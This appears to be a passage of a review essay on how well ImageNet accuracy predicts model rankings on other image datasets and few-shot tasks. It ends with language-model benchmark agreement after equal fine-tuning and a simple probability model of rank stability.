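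A relation could be weak because the task is nearly solved, which leaves better models little room to improve. That probably explains EuroSAT, where all 14 models score between 98.7% and 99.3%. It doesn't explain the eye dataset, where stronger augmentation alone raised a ResNet-50's score by about 0.03 (a score of 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians). Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation when they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with the same set-up, which makes it less likely that differences in training recipe among the downloaded models hid a relation.

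They suggest that the datasets themselves are the cause, since a model trained on web images may learn what other web images look like. They measured the difference with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two datasets' features. Their six datasets are 152 to 231 from ImageNet, and Kornblith's 12 are 40 to 183. The ranges overlap, since Kornblith's Aircraft dataset (183) is further from ImageNet than their cassava leaf dataset (179). The ranking of Kornblith's three ResNets also reversed on Aircraft, so distance may matter more than whether the images came from the web.

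Distance can't be the whole explanation either. Skin lesions had the strongest relation with ImageNet accuracy here, at 0.77, but the weakest in Ericsson's few-shot comparison of self-supervised models, at −0.16. EuroSAT's relation was weaker here, at 0.47, than in Ericsson's comparison, at 0.81. The number of labels, the adaptation method and the room for improvement can apparently change how well ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on the same kind of image.

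The other practical datasets were often a better guide than ImageNet. Fang and colleagues predicted each dataset's scores from ImageNet accuracy, from the average score on the other five datasets, and from both. Using both predicted scores significantly better than ImageNet accuracy alone on every dataset except EuroSAT, but better than the average alone on only two. On cassava leaves, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 55% of the variation among the 19 models, the average alone explained 75%, and both together explained 74% after adjusting for the extra predictor.

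A small ConvNeXt came first or second on every dataset except EuroSAT, while EfficientNet-B4, which has slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, never placed above third. So the pathologist might learn more from a model's results on other plant diseases, or even on camera-trap photos of animals, than from its ImageNet score. But Fang's models learned from thousands of labeled images, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with five per class.

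*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) tests convolutional architectures on datasets that include images of cracked concrete, power lines and reefs. According to Fang and colleagues, it tested 500 architectures and found that ImageNet accuracy correlated poorly with accuracy on these datasets when the networks trained from scratch, and better when they started from ImageNet weights. So retrained architectures don't keep their ranking on every dataset. The six architectures in Salaudeen and Hardt's study may have kept theirs because that study's new dataset is as large as ImageNet and also consists of web pictures sorted by noun.

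*BioBench* (2025) compares 46 pretrained models on nine scientific image tasks. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on these tasks is 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. The paper puts the chance that the worse of two models has the higher ImageNet accuracy at 22% for all the models and 30% for those above 75%. These percentages are probably too low, because they fit the formula for Kendall's τ (the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders), while the paper's correlations are Spearman's coefficients. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, those coefficients imply about 31% and 36%.

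### An argument for trusting rankings

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what someone has to assume to get from a benchmark score to a broader conclusion. They borrow the approach from psychological testing, where a score on an intelligence test supports a claim about ability only with further assumptions. Their ImageNet example starts from the claim that a model's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate on image classification in general. This takes three steps:

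1. **Generalisation.** The error on the test images reflects the error on further images from the same source. This holds if the images are independent of the models, are random draws from one source and are numerous enough.
2. **Extrapolation.** The error on ImageNet reflects the error on other image-classification benchmarks. This holds if performance stays similar across other problems and image sources, and if other ways of scoring give compatible results.
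3. **Conceptualisation.** The error across benchmarks reflects the error on the task itself. This holds if the benchmarks capture what matters in image classification, represent their classes well and use a sensible measure of success.

Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the first step well supported, despite years of reuse of the same test images. The second step fails for absolute error, because scores drop sharply even when the new images closely imitate the old ones. The third holds only partly. An estimated 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label but only one official label. The original competition also accepted any set of five guesses that included the official label, so a model could be marked correct even if its other four guesses had nothing to do with the image.

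Freiesleben and Zezulka then weaken the claim from error rates to rankings, and the second step holds for this weaker claim. Their evidence includes Recht's test set, Kornblith's transfer results and Salaudeen and Hardt's retrained architectures. They also cite Shirali and Hardt's *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, which describes a dataset of ImageNet's classes collected by searching captions. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on this dataset, but their ranking was stable. They conclude that ImageNet rankings are good enough to track engineering progress in computer vision, but that absolute ImageNet scores aren't a reliable guide to error elsewhere.

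The evidence that rankings carry over is weaker than it looks because the studies don't all rank the same thing. Extrapolating from one benchmark to another assumes that a model keeps its rank. Recht's team tested the same models twice. Salaudeen and Hardt compared architectures, with different weights on each dataset. Kornblith and colleagues mostly started from the ImageNet weights but trained a new classifier on thousands of labelled images. None of the studies tested fixed features with five labelled images per class.

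In that case, the few-shot evidence counts against extrapolating ImageNet rankings to new data. ImageNet accuracy barely predicts average few-shot accuracy among Luo's supervised models, and among self-supervised models the relation breaks down for the highest-ranked models and on skin lesions. The argument is better supported as a claim about which architectures were worth developing, though Fang's results limit that claim too. Freiesleben and Zezulka's method allows for this, since it requires people to narrow a conclusion until the evidence supports it.

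### Equal preparation in language models

Rankings of language models often disagree, even between benchmarks meant to test similar skills. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) attributes part of this disagreement to differences in training data. Some developers include material similar to the test tasks and others don't, so a weaker model can rank higher because it was trained on more of that material.

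Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks in subjects such as maths, medicine and general knowledge. They ranked the models on each benchmark twice, once as downloaded and once after fine-tuning every model on that benchmark's training examples. The average Kendall's τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks would on average put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

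*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar gain in agreement between two maths benchmarks, using a model adaptation method that needs no training examples.

Fang and colleagues found something similar with image models. After fine-tuning, the models' rankings on most of the practical datasets resembled each other more than they resembled the ImageNet ranking. If rankings agree better after equal preparation, few-shot comparisons with frozen features should be especially unreliable, because each model relies on whatever its original training taught it. But equal preparation isn't enough by itself, since Fang and colleagues fine-tuned all their models in the same way and ImageNet accuracy still predicted little among the better models.

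### Conditions under which rankings have held

Rankings have carried over best when the new task was the same type as the benchmark task, the models were trained with the same procedure, the new images resembled the benchmark images, and the models' benchmark accuracies were far apart. No study varied all four conditions separately, but a few comparisons come close to isolating one.

The twelve self-supervised models show the effect of changing the images alone. Their weights, classes and classifiers stayed the same, and their ranking changed only when drawings replaced photographs. The best evidence on the effect of the training procedure is still Kornblith's 16 networks, which closely kept their ImageNet ranking only when they were all trained the same way.

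Results for two common networks suggest that rankings can depend on the type of task, including how the networks are adapted and how many labels are available. A small ConvNeXt beat a ResNet-50 on five of Fang's six datasets, by 4.6 points on camera-trap animals and 1.1 on cassava leaves. In Luo's few-shot comparison, the smallest ConvNeXt was about a point behind a ResNet-50. Both studies tested classification with new classes, but Fang fine-tuned the networks on thousands of labels, while Luo averaged frozen features over a handful of labeled examples.

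The effect of the gap between models can be estimated by adding a second skill to Recht's model. Suppose the new task depends on ImageNet skill plus another skill that is unrelated to it and varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. Two networks then keep their order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{0.2\sqrt2}\right)$$

This is 96% for the earlier pair, with 86% and 76% on ImageNet, and 56% for networks with 77% and 76%. A new self-supervised method typically leads its predecessor by about one point on ImageNet, and under these assumptions that lead would predict which network does better on the new task only slightly more reliably than a coin toss.
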